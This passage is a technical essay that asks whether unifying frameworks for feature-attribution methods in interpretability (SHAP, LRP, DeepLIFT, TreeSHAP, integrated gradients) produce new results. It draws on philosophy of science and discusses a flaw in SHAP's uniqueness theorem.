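# Unifying frameworks in interpretability research: new results or new names for old ones?

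## What a unifying framework is and what would count as progress

Interpretability researchers try to explain why trained machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. They have invented many explanation methods, each with its own name and motivation. Since 2016, they have repeatedly shown that several methods that looked different are special cases of one formula. Such a formula is called a unifying framework, and each method follows from it once someone fixes the choices it leaves open. Some frameworks led to new methods or theorems, while others restated familiar results in new notation. The proofs look much alike in both cases, so we need a way to tell the two kinds of framework apart.

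Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, is an early example. It passes a neural network's output score backwards, layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it. Gradient × input, a much simpler method, multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature by that feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues proved in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016) that the two methods return the same numbers on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values unchanged and turn negative values into zero. The proof assumes that LRP includes the network's additive constants when dividing the score and that a small stabilising term shrinks to zero.

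The two methods agree because the intermediate activations cancel. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, LRP gives unit i the fraction aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ of unit j's relevance. Unit j likewise receives the fraction aⱼwⱼₖ/aₖ of the relevance of unit k in the layer after that. Multiplying the two fractions cancels aⱼ. If k is the output unit, its relevance equals its own activation, so aₖ cancels too. This leaves aᵢwᵢⱼwⱼₖ, the activation of unit i times the product of the weights along the path. Summing over paths gives the activation times the gradient, since active ReLUs have slope one and inactive ones pass nothing back under either method. Agreement between the two methods on such a network therefore doesn't confirm either one, because both perform the same calculation.

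### Models, predictions and attributions

Here, a model is a function f with numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The input is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a review. The output is a prediction, often a score for each of several classes. A feature attribution gives every input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. For images, researchers usually show these scores as a heatmap, a copy of the image's grid in which each pixel is coloured by its score, for example red where the pixel raised the output and blue where it lowered it.

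Measuring how much a feature contributed to a prediction requires a baseline, which is a reference input that stands for the absence of information, commonly all zeros or the average of the data. Many methods are designed to satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, note that this property is also called efficiency, summation to delta and conservation.

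Two attributions can differ without either being wrong. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts total capital after ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. The two attributions rank the investments differently because the derivatives measure how much an extra dollar would add, while the contributions measure how much of the total came from each investment.

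The methods that later frameworks try to unite fall into a few kinds. Perturbation methods alter or remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to the input, which can be computed for all features in one or a few backward passes through the network. Surrogate methods fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the original model near one input and use its coefficients as the explanation. Concept methods look for directions in a network's internal activations that correspond to things people can name; the sparse autoencoder is a recent tool for this. Component methods, which belong to mechanistic interpretability, intervene on neurons, attention heads or whole layers and measure the effect. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues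 (2025) argue that work on input features and internal components uses the same techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations) and differs mainly in what it applies them to.

### Why agreement on a linear model proves little

For the model f = 3a + 2b, the prediction is 11 at a = 1 and b = 4, and 0 at the baseline a = b = 0.

Gradient × input multiplies the slopes, 3 and 2, by the values, 1 and 4, and returns 3 and 8. Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records the drop in output. Removing a lowers the output from 11 to 8, a drop of 3, and removing b instead lowers it to 3, a drop of 8.

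The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players, and it is the quantity behind the popular method SHAP. It adds the features one by one and averages each feature's marginal contribution over all possible orders. For N features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of features that omits i, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values and the rest sit at the baseline. The rule v is the value function. With two features there are only two orders. If a comes first, it adds 3 and b then adds 8. If b comes first, it adds 8 and a then adds 3. The averages are again 3 and 8.

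The agreement ends when the features interact. The table gives the scores for a and b on the linear model and on f = a × b², at the same input and baseline.

| Method | Scores on 3a + 2b (output 11) | Scores on a × b² (output 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 and 8 | 16 and 32 |
| Occlusion | 3 and 8 | 16 and 16 |
| Shapley value | 3 and 8 | 8 and 8 |

Only the Shapley values still add up to the output. Ancona and colleagues state more generally that, with a zero baseline, occlusion, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all produce exact Shapley values on a linear model but different attributions on non-linear ones.

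For a linear model, the attributions are fully determined if a method satisfies completeness, gives zero to any feature the model ignores, and is linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. Take the model 3a + 2b with a = 1 and b = 4. The function "a" ignores b, so b gets 0 and, by completeness, a gets the function's whole value, 1. Likewise, the function "b" gives 0 to a and 4 to b. By linearity, any such method must then give 3 to a and 8 to b in the full model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) extends this to smooth non-linear models, showing that any attribution that satisfies completeness, linearity and a related condition called sensitivity equals gradient × input plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear.

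Agreement on linear models is therefore not evidence of a deep unity among methods. The methods differ in how they divide credit for interactions between features, and a linear model has no interactions because each feature has the same effect whatever the others do. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) rewrites each method as a rule for allocating interaction effects. Under its scheme, the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the features involved, which is why a and b each received 8.

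### Three tests and a counterfactual question

Papers that propose frameworks often judge them by how many methods they cover. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes methods by three free choices (how to remove features, which model behaviour to analyse, and how to summarise each feature's influence) and presents the result as considerably broader than earlier unifications. *GRALIS* (May 2026), a later framework, faults the 2020 scheme for excluding Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for image networks, and another predecessor for leaving out SHAP and the surrogate method LIME. But broad coverage is easy to achieve, because a formula with enough free choices can accommodate almost any method, including bad ones. A longer list of special cases does not necessarily teach us anything new about any of them.

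Looking at what a framework produced is more informative. I count three kinds of output as new consequences: a method that does something earlier methods did badly or not at all, a result that nobody knew before and that later work confirmed, and an evaluation that other researchers adopted. A framework that has produced none of these has relabelled its material, though the relabelling may still be useful.

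Each test should also include a check on whether the result depended on the framework or would have appeared anyway. The 2016 paper that proved the LRP equivalence also introduced DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. DeepLIFT found both planted patterns in an example DNA sequence, while gradient × input missed one. But Shrikumar and colleagues derived DeepLIFT from requirements on how contributions should add up, without using the equivalence, so the method should not be counted as a result of the equivalence.

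The question matters for theorems too. The 2017 framework of Ancona and colleagues implies that LRP equals gradient × input on ReLU networks, but they note that two groups had already proved this in 2016, so the framework restated a known result. They also proposed a new metric, Sensitivity-n, which passes the evaluation test if others adopted it.

Consolidation, which restates known results together, is still valuable because it can make them easier to compare, implement or teach. Ancona and colleagues' formulation lets a programmer compute LRP by overriding one gradient function in standard software, with no custom layers. The equivalence shown in 2016 meant that comparing DeepLIFT with gradient × input also compared it with LRP. Known defects may also carry over from one method to others. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* suggests that gradient × input's tendency to act like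 an edge detector could extend to every method that meets its conditions. Zhang and colleagues credit one attribution framework with four similar benefits: conceptual coherence, direct comparison of methods, theory that covers many methods at once, and practical recommendations. The last two can lead to new consequences if someone proves the theorem or shows that the recommendation works.

### Unification in the philosophy of science

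Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether unifying is the same as explaining. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, held that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent facts people have to accept. His example was the kinetic theory of gases. Before it, physicists had to accept the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law of diffusion, and the specific heats of gases as separate facts. Afterwards they could derive all three from the single fact that molecules obey the laws of mechanics.

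Friedman saw that someone could exploit this by joining four laws with the word "and", which produces a single sentence without helping anyone understand more. He answered that the joined sentence still breaks into four parts, and scientists could have grounds to accept each one without the others, so the count has not fallen. Kitcher criticized the details in 1976, and Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification*, argue that changing one element of Friedman's account answers that objection.

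In Kitcher's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* summarises it, unification is greater when more conclusions can be derived from fewer patterns of argument, and when those patterns are more stringent, meaning that they restrict more tightly what can fill their blanks. Adding free choices to a framework so that it covers one more method makes it less stringent.

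Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, is the source closest to the three tests. He judged a series of theories progressive if each new theory predicted some unexpected fact and at least some of these predictions came true. He called a new version that only redescribed the old material a "linguistic" reinterpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* adds that a prediction counts as novel only if neither a rival theory nor common knowledge already supplied it. The counterfactual question applies the same standard. Lakatos had empirical theories in mind, but many results about attribution methods are theorems, so his criterion applies to them by analogy, with a previously unknown theorem in place of a novel fact.

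Morrison (2000), in *Unifying Scientific Theories*, argued that unifying and explaining often have little to do with each other. One of her examples is Newton's law of gravitation, which covers planets and comets with one equation but does not explain how the force acts. Another is the joining of Mendelian genetics with natural selection, where R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about how evolution proceeded. Plutynski (2005), in *Explanatory Unification and the Early Synthesis*, replied that Morrison's standard for explanation is too strict, since a mathematical demonstration can explain why something must be so, or how it is possible, without giving a mechanism.

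Both positions fit the linear example. The short derivation from completeness and linearity explains, in Plutynski's sense, why the methods had to return 3 and 8, but not how any particular network reached a decision. Attribution frameworks mostly unify facts about explanation methods, and a shorter list of those facts can leave the networks as opaque as before. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat unification and fruitfulness as separate criteria for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. They define unification by how far an explanation ties separate observations together, and fruitfulness by the probability it assigns to data that were not available when someone proposed it, much as machine-learning researchers score a model on a held-out test set.

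### Late and invisible payoffs

One objection is that such tests come too early, because clear notation may prove useful only decades later, or in ways that leave no record. Maxwell published his dynamical theory of the electromagnetic field in 1865. *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories* (2001), a review of Morrison's book, repeats her observation that physicists accepted the theory only after Hertz's experiments of 1887 had confirmed free electromagnetic waves. A test applied in 1875 would have missed that success. Lakatos himself allowed that confirmation "may take an indefinite time".

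Confirmation can come long after a theory is proposed, so any verdict on a framework is provisional. But Maxwell's theory already implied that electromagnetic waves exist before Hertz detected them. Lakatos argued that logical analysis can show at once whether a theory has excess content, meaning that it predicts more than its predecessor, and that only the confirmation has to wait. If nobody can derive a new theorem, method or test from a framework, it has no prediction waiting to be confirmed. The verdict changes if someone derives one later.

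A unifying framework can have real benefits that are hard to observe. For example, a researcher who knows that two methods coincide may skip a pointless experiment, and no one will record the saving. It is fair to credit this as consolidation and to look for the traces that consolidation usually leaves in shared software, teaching, or benchmarks that stop listing one method under two names. If there are no traces, proponents of any framework could claim the same benefit, so the claim gives no reason to prefer one framework to another.

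## SHAP and the class of additive explanations, 2016–2017

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) scores the input features of a model by their Shapley values. It is one of the most widely used explanation methods, and it came out of a unifying framework, so it makes a good first case for the three tests. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington published the framework in two versions. The workshop paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended a Shapley-based method by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and argued that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and an older regression technique all compute or approximate the same quantity. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) extended the list to six methods, named the scores SHAP values and restated the theory. The algorithms in these papers hold up much better than the theorems, which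 are mostly older results and include one that is false as printed.

### One form for six methods

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model that imitates the original one near a single input x. They first simplify x to N features that can each be present (1) or absent (0), such as the words of a review or patches of an image. A list z of ones and zeros records which features are present. A mapping hₓ turns z back into something the original model can process, for example by replacing each absent patch with the average of its neighbours. The explanation model is

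g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

where φᵢ is the score of feature i and φ₀ is the value when every feature is absent. Lundberg and Lee call any method whose explanation has this form an additive feature attribution method. The six methods differ in what absence means and in how they choose the scores.

| Method | What a 0 stands for | How the method chooses the scores |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A word deleted, or an image patch averaged away | Weighted linear regression on the outputs for altered inputs |
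| DeepLIFT | The feature at its reference value | A backward pass that divides the change in output from the reference |
| LRP | The feature at zero | The DeepLIFT pass with every reference activation at zero |
| Shapley regression values | The feature left out of a retrained model | The Shapley formula, with one model trained per subset of features |
| Shapley sampling values | The feature's value replaced by draws from the training data | The Shapley formula, estimated from a sample |
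| Quantitative input influence | As for Shapley sampling values | A nearly identical sampling estimate, developed independently |

For DeepLIFT the fit takes one line. Its scores add up to f(x) − f(r), where r is the reference input, so setting φ₀ = f(r) makes g equal to f(x) when all features are present. LIME needs no translation, because it already fits a function g of this form. It minimises

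L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures the mismatch between g and f on a sample of altered inputs, π weights those inputs by their nearness to x, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. Nothing in this objective forces LIME's scores to add up exactly to the prediction.

The additive form alone is a very weak condition. Any N + 1 numbers define a function g, so a method that assigned scores at random would also belong to the class. Membership therefore means only that the six methods share a format, in which each feature gets one number and the numbers are summed. Any further content in the framework must come from the conditions that Lundberg and Lee then place on the numbers.

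### Three properties and a sickness score

Lundberg and Lee require three properties. Local accuracy, which is completeness under another name, requires φ₀ and the scores of the present features to add up to f(x). Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from x. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its score is at least as large too.

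According to the paper's Theorem 1, only the Shapley values of the value function v(S) = f(hₓ(S)) have all three properties. For SHAP values, Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, a choice that other researchers dispute. To make this expectation computable, Lundberg and Lee suggest assuming that the features are independent and, optionally, that the model is linear.

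One of their examples is a sickness score for a patient who may have a fever and a cough. The score is 2 with both symptoms, 5 with exactly one and 0 with neither. For a patient who has both, fever raises the score by 5 if it is counted first and lowers it by 3 if it is counted after the cough. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Cough also gets 1, so the two values sum to the output of 2.

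Removing either symptom from the full input gives a different answer, 2 − 5 = −3 for each. Each value is correct for the removal of one symptom, but the two add up to −6, which violates local accuracy.

### The Shapley kernel

LIME's inventors chose its weights π by rule of thumb, giving more weight to altered inputs that stay close to x. Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make the same regression return Shapley values. Their Theorem 2 gives the answer. With squared loss and no penalty for complexity, the weight of an altered input with s features present must be

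π = (N − 1) / ( C(N, s) × s × (N − s) )

where C(N, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The weight is infinite at s = 0 and s = N, which forces g to match the model exactly when no features or all features are present. Otherwise it is largest for nearly empty and nearly full subsets. With ten features, a subset containing one feature has weight 1/10 and a subset containing five has weight 1/700. LIME's weights, by contrast, only fall as more features go missing.

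The sickness score shows that this matters. With two features, each single-symptom input has weight 1/2, so the regression minimises ½(5 − φ₁)² + ½(5 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 2. The solution is φ₁ = φ₂ = 1, which again matches the Shapley values. If the weights instead halve with each symptom removed (1 for both symptoms, ½ for one, ¼ for none), as in a nearness rule, and the constraint is dropped, the best fit gives −⅓ for each symptom and about 3.6 for φ₀. The explanation then predicts about 2.9 for a patient whose score is 2. Both attributions have changed sign because of the weights alone. Lundberg and Lee had reported such a reversal in 2016 on a ten-feature decision tree, when they compared their kernel with LIME's standard one.

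### The missing symmetry axiom

Theorem 1 rests on H. Peyton Young's 1985 proof that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing a payoff that satisfies efficiency, strong monotonicity and symmetry. Efficiency corresponds to local accuracy and strong monotonicity to consistency. Symmetry requires that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. The 2016 workshop paper listed symmetry among its assumptions, but the 2017 paper dropped it as redundant in this setting.

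The sickness score refutes that claim. Take a rule that always adds fever first and cough second. Fever receives 5 and cough receives −3, which add up to 2, so the rule satisfies local accuracy. Missingness adds no constraint because both symptoms are present. The rule is also consistent. Fever's score is v({fever}) − v(∅), which is one of the marginal contributions compared in the consistency condition, so if none of them falls from one model to another, the score cannot fall either. The same argument works for cough. Yet the two symptoms receive different scores even though they play identical roles in the model. The three properties as printed therefore allow at least two answers, and reversing the order gives another.

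Aaron Fisher's comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* proves more generally that any weighted average over orderings, with non-negative weights that sum to one, satisfies local accuracy and consistency. Fisher traces the error to a line in the supplementary proof that assumes, without stating it, that the names of the features make no difference, which is a stronger assumption than symmetry. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, finds the error at the same step. In the thesis's counterexample, the output is 3 for two features together and 1 for either alone, and a fixed order assigns them 2 and 1.

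The formula printed with the theorem was wrong too. It weights each subset as if the feature were about to be added, but measures the contribution of a feature already in the subset. Van Batenburg applies it to an input with two present features and one absent feature, where the output is 1 with either present feature alone and 2 with both. The printed formula gives each present feature ½, so the scores add up to 1, half of the output. Fisher calls this a small typo and says the authors' errata document notes it. A corollary on linear models contains a similar mistake. It gives feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) and sets φ₀ to the model's constant b, but the total equals f(x) only if φ₀ is the average prediction, b + Σ wᵢE[xᵢ].

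The theorem is easy to repair. Van Batenburg proves uniqueness by adding symmetry back and restricting both symmetry and consistency to the features present in the input. Without this restriction, missingness can conflict with symmetry. An absent feature might contribute exactly as much as a present one, and missingness would then set the absent feature's score to zero and symmetry would force the present feature's score to zero too. The repaired theorem is Young's result applied to models. It no longer includes the part that went beyond Young, the claim that symmetry was redundant, because that claim was false.

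Symmetry also isn't always desirable. Fisher imagines an analyst estimating the probability that a health worker has COVID-19 from a cough check, a fever check and a nasal swab. If the analyst learns of the fever before the swab result, the fever raises the estimate by 0.10. If the positive swab comes first and the fever next, the fever adds only 0.03. Averaging over all six orders gives the fever a value of about 0.07. In practice the swab usually comes last, so an analyst could reasonably put more weight on the orders in which people actually collect the evidence.

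*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) had already turned this freedom into a method, one variant of which counts only orderings in which known causes come before their effects. The correction to Theorem 1 also led back to known mathematics, since game theorists had studied the same family decades earlier as "random-order values". *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) credits Weber with showing that this family results from replacing symmetry with a monotonicity condition.

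Even with symmetry restored, the guarantee concerns only the effects of including or leaving out features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) discusses the model X₁ + X₂ with both inputs equal to 2. The two inputs can receive different scores if their averages differ, because each score measures an input's difference from its own average.

### What was already known

Shapley defined the value in 1953, and Young supplied the characterisation that Theorem 1 uses. Theorem 2 also has a precursor in Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau (1988), who showed that the Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem. *Shapley, LIME and SHAP* (Pei, 2018) states and proves their result. If the fitted scores must add up to v(all) − v(∅), any weights proportional to 1/C(N − 2, s − 1) give the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's kernel simplifies to this form, with 1/N as the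 constant of proportionality.

They apparently found it independently. The May 2017 preprint of their paper does not cite the 1988 work. It reports a proof only for models with up to ten inputs, and for larger models it reports checks on thousands of random models. The final version refers to a proof in its supplement and adds a footnote acknowledging the parallel with "an equivalent constrained quadratic minimization formulation" from econometrics.

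Shapley values had also been used to explain predictions before SHAP. Lipovetsky and Conklin applied them to linear regression in 2001, to divide credit among correlated variables. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used them to explain individual predictions in 2010. According to Pei, their 2014 paper already contained the definition based on expected output that Lundberg and Lee adopted. Lundberg and Lee credit the 2014 paper with the formula for linear models. Datta, Sen and Zick published quantitative input influence in 2016. In lecture slides, Su-In Lee (2022) says SHAP popularised Shapley values in machine learning and lists earlier work by three of these groups. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* gives a similar history, in which wide adoption followed the 2017 paper and its Python library.

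The theory's remaining contribution is to connect LIME and DeepLIFT, both new in 2016, to the Shapley value, which the workshop paper did later that year. Until then, the choices these methods left open had been justified largely by intuition. The connection was more than consolidation, because Lundberg and Lee used it to build estimators as well as to describe the methods together.

### Kernel SHAP

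Computing Shapley values exactly for N features takes 2ᴺ evaluations of the value function, which is infeasible for most models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and later Datta and colleagues, estimated each feature's value separately by sampling. Kernel SHAP instead samples subsets of features, evaluates the model on each and fits a single regression weighted by the Shapley kernel, so every evaluation contributes to every feature's score.

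Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP, Shapley sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of a hundred. They repeated each estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the spread. Kernel SHAP needed fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling to reach similar accuracy, particularly with a penalty that favours sparse solutions. LIME's scores could settle on clearly different values from those of the other two methods. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), one reviewer singled out the much lower variance as a very significant contribution, but complained that the paper did not discuss running time or how many evaluations a user needs.

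This passes the method test. The counterfactual question is harder, because the 1988 result already contained the regression. But that result had been in print for almost thirty years, and both groups that explained predictions with Shapley values still relied on sampling. Lundberg and Lee arrived at the regression by asking when LIME would satisfy their three properties, which makes sense to ask only once the two methods are in one class. It is reasonable to credit the framework with the estimator, but not with the theorem behind it.

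A later attempt to place SHAP in a wider theory has produced less so far. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, relate SHAP's estimation algorithm to functional ANOVA, which splits a function into effects of single features, pairs and larger groups. They trace the difficulties of approximating SHAP largely to the choice of feature distribution and the number of these effects to estimate. They find the connection illuminating but call its immediate practical consequences "not obvious".

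### Deep SHAP and the revision of DeepLIFT

Neural networks allow an approximation that takes less computation, because they consist of simple components whose Shapley values have closed formulas. Deep SHAP computes the Shapley values φᵢ of each component and divides each by xᵢ − E[xᵢ], the difference between the component's input and its average, to get a multiplier. The algorithm multiplies and adds these multipliers backwards through the network, as the chain rule does with derivatives, and finally multiplies by the difference at the input layer. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), Deep SHAP in practice runs DeepLIFT against many baselines and averages the results.

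SHAP also influenced DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues' original DeepLIFT passes credit through a nonlinear unit using a rule now called Rescale, which multiplies each contribution by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its total input. Their revised paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), added an optional rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative contributions separately. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) states that RevealCancel was originally meant to bring DeepLIFT closer to SHAP values.

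For a unit that computes max(0, a − b), with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, the total input is −2 and the output is 0, the same as at the baseline. Rescale multiplies by 0/(−2) = 0, so both features score zero. RevealCancel groups the contributions by sign and computes exact Shapley values for the two groups. The positive group adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so a receives the average, ½. The negative group adds nothing if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so b receives −½. The rule is named for revealing that the two inputs cancel.

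*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) generalizes this into a scheme that divides a unit's inputs into K groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group and shares it out proportionally within the group. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups can bring the approximation closer to the true values, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with K.

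The revision of DeepLIFT is the clearest case of the framework changing somebody else's method. A NIPS reviewer noted that other researchers had already cited early versions of the SHAP paper to justify improvements, and gave the new DeepLIFT as an example. Lundberg and Lee also tested the change on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They masked up to 20% of the pixels in an image of an 8, choosing those that each method rated most important for telling it from a 3, and measured how much the network's odds changed. On 20 random images, methods closer to the Shapley values did better. The sample is small, but the test does measure the network's own response.

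Deep SHAP has weaker guarantees than its name suggests. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimators, so more baselines or more computing time will not remove the error. It cites an experiment in which a rival method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, had lower bias than DeepLIFT. Max SHAP, the third new algorithm in the 2017 paper, covers functions that return the largest of their inputs. The submitted version had a flaw. A reviewer tried inputs of 10 and 6 with reference values of 9 and 0, and the algorithm would have given the second input a score of 3 even though it can never affect the maximum. The reviewer later confirmed that the authors had corrected the problems.

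### TreeSHAP

The most consequential algorithm came shortly after the 2017 preprint, when *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced an exact attribution method for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) developed the method further in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

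The first, slow method finds the expected output when only the features in S are known. It follows each tree from its root and, if a split uses a known feature, takes the branch that matches the input. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages their results in proportion to the training examples that went each way. Repeating this for every subset takes on the order of TL2ᴺ steps, where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves per tree and N the number of features. The later paper *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the order as TLN2ᴺ for scoring all N features.

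TreeSHAP avoids the repetition by sending all the subsets down the tree together. At each branch it records what share of the subsets would go that way. It keeps a separate record for each subset size, because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. This reduces the running time to the order of TLD², where D is the maximum depth. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, TL2ᴺ is about 10³⁶ and TLD² is about 10⁸. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a model of that size in 0.08 seconds. Developers merged the algorithm into XGBoost and LightGBM, two standard packages for training such models.

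The consistency property also exposed a defect in older scores. Lundberg and colleagues compare two small trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough. In model A, the risk is 80 with both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that a cough always adds 10. The Saabas method, previously the only tree-specific way to explain a single prediction, credits the feature used at each split with the resulting change in the average output. Model A splits on fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms, fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Model B splits on cough first, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough's score drops from 40 to 25 even though model B relies on it more. With Shapley values, cough rises from 30 to 35 and fever stays at 30.

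They attribute the failure to Saabas's use of a single order, but the symmetry counterexample shows that this explanation is incomplete. A single order is consistent as long as it stays fixed. If both trees added fever first, cough's score would rise from 40 to 45. The Saabas method fails because its order depends on how each tree splits. Since a fixed order is also consistent, the paper's statement that SHAP values are the only consistent and locally accurate scores needs symmetry as an extra condition.

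TreeSHAP clearly passes the method test, but it depends less on the framework than Kernel SHAP does. The algorithm needs only the Shapley formula and a way to compute expected outputs in a tree, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's work had supplied the definition by 2014. The additive class gave Lundberg and his colleagues a reason to prefer Shapley values for trees, and the first TreeSHAP paper presents it that way. Nobody had found the algorithm before then, though someone might have done so without the class.

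### The user studies

Lundberg and Lee also claimed that SHAP agrees better with human intuition. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to assign credit in two simple settings. Thirty people divided the sickness score between fever and cough. Fifty-two read a story about three men who earn a dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earn $5, and the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answer in each setting with the methods' output and reported much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

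Lundberg and colleagues ran a similar study for TreeSHAP, in which 34 people saw model A's tree and divided a 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is what Shapley values give. Fewer people gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

These results are weak evidence of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. The participants and the methods both had access to the whole function. In the sickness example, different rules correctly give 1 and 1, −3 and −3, or 5 and −3 from the same four outputs, so the study could only show which rule people find fair. With a trained network of millions of parameters, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and an explanation that looks natural may misdescribe the computation. The tasks also had only two or three features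 each, and a NIPS reviewer objected that the authors had chosen the cases to favour SHAP.

That reviewer proposed a case in which intuition and SHAP disagree. An image filter with a negative bias returns zero unless the image matches its pattern closely enough. When it returns zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, while SHAP may give positive scores to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest. Similarly, the unit max(0, a − b) can output 0 while its inputs score ½ and −½. The disagreement arguably counts in SHAP's favour here, because the scores show a cancellation that the intuitive answer leaves out, so agreement with people can mislead in either direction.

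### SHAP in 2025 and 2026

SHAP remains a standard tool. The paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar when van Batenburg wrote about it in October 2025. *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, also from 2025, describes SHAP scores as arguably among the most widely used methods for rating feature importance. It also cites a series of studies on their limitations and proposes a new definition, along with changes to the existing software that remove some known faults while slowing it only negligibly.

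The original algorithms are still used well outside the settings Lundberg and Lee built them for. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values for neural network decoders, with the average of the training data as the reference input.

Theoretical work has turned to symmetry, the axiom that the 2017 paper dropped. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) still ranks SHAP among the most studied attribution schemes, but points out that Shapley values may fail to distinguish heavily correlated features, since symmetry requires equal scores for features that carry the same information. It therefore studies how to compute asymmetric Shapley values efficiently. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* also relaxes symmetry, so that the scores can reflect a user's order of priority among the players.

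## Equivalences among gradient-based attribution methods, from 2016

The 2016 proof that LRP equals gradient × input covers two methods and one kind of unit. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues compared four methods on networks with any nonlinearity and worked out when the methods agree. Their framework is a stronger claim than the additive class behind SHAP because it specifies most of the calculation, not just the format of an explanation, so a method can fail to fit it.

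### Four methods in one form

Each unit of a network computes z = Σ wᵢaᵢ + b, a weighted sum of the activations that feed it plus a constant b called the bias. It then applies a nonlinearity f, such as a ReLU, and passes on the activation f(z). Let S(x) be the network's output for the input x, and let x̄ be the baseline.

Gradient × input gives feature i the score xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at the input. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

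(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores satisfy completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues note that economists already knew the formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule for dividing the cost of a project among its participants.

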